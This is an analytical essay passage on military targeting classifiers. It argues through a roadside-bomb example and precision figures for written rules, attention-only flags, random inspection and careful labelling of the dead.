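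In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski reported that the Australian military had tested symbol recognition in the field, but they saw no military seeking tools mainly to protect civilians. There is little public evidence that this has changed. The reported alerts about old target data are a related safeguard, though the sources said officials bypassed them. The AI assistant that Turse described was meant to speed up the work of a reduced civilian-protection staff. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use targeting systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

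### When a rule fails its test

Suppose the team finally tests the roadside rule. Of 10,000 people who stop beside roads at night, 500 dig, and inspectors find that ten of those had planted a bomb. The rule's precision is 2%. That is far too low for a label, but it is still 20 times the base rate. The team could do one of three things:

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an open, written rule: "If someone digs here at night, inspect the road before a convoy uses it" | Anyone who applies it can read it, question it and change it | People can't apply it to a million clips, and opponents can adapt if they learn of it |
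| Use a classifier only to direct attention | It can rank far more places for inspection than people can | Users may start to treat a flag as a finding |
| Do not build the classifier | Software cannot spread the rule or give it false precision | Analysts may go on using the rule without any record |

A written rule is the best default where staff can handle the number of cases, and it is also easier to correct. Forces in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski report that later analysis found this had increased harm overall, because troops had lost one of their few ways to warn drivers. CNA's findings also led to new written guidance on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year. Other changes in the war may have contributed, but analysts could compare results before and after a known change.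 A classifier that had learned the old practice from thousands of labels would have been much harder to correct.

Using a flag to direct attention is reasonable when someone will check it independently before anyone suffers serious harm. Sending inspectors to all 500 holes would waste 49 trips for every bomb found, while firing on all 500 people would mean attacking 49 innocent people for every bomber. To keep people from treating a flag as a finding, the system can show a location without a status, delete the flag after the inspection, and block its use in target files. The unit must also keep inspecting some places at random, or its records will soon contain only the holes that the classifier chose.

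A team should not build a classifier when nobody will be able to check its answers and a mistake can't be undone. Both conditions usually hold for a classifier that learns to identify a "combatant" from video alone, and analysts' own intuition about who is a combatant seldom meets Kahneman and Klein's requirements. If the team stops the project, the unit should also stop accepting the rule by itself as grounds for an attack. Otherwise analysts will keep making the same mistakes themselves, though probably fewer of them.

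### Does waiting for better labels cost lives?

Commanders can fairly object that bombs will keep killing people while a team inspects holes and rewrites labels. Suppose a classifier would let the unit stop three more bombers a month, each of whom would otherwise kill two people. A six-month delay would then result in 36 more deaths.

Whether deploying early would save lives overall depends on the classifier's precision. In the original roadside example, 9 of 109 flags were right. If the unit attacked everyone flagged, stopping 18 bombers in six months would mean attacking about 200 innocent people. With 90% precision, it would mean attacking two. The law of war doesn't let a commander decide by subtracting the innocent people killed from the lives saved, but the objection is much stronger at 90% precision. The unit can't know its classifier's precision without the checked outcomes it would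 skip by deploying early.

Until a classifier has been tested, the unit can inspect suspicious holes from the first day, along with some chosen at random, and store every result. These inspections protect convoys and produce better labels. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend a similar delay, called tactical patience, in which forces take more time to verify a target when the situation allows.

Soldiers under fire may have to act within seconds on poor evidence, and no labelling policy can change that. But whoever records the incident afterwards has more time. If nobody established who the dead man was, the entry should list him as "unknown", even if the decision to shoot was reasonable.
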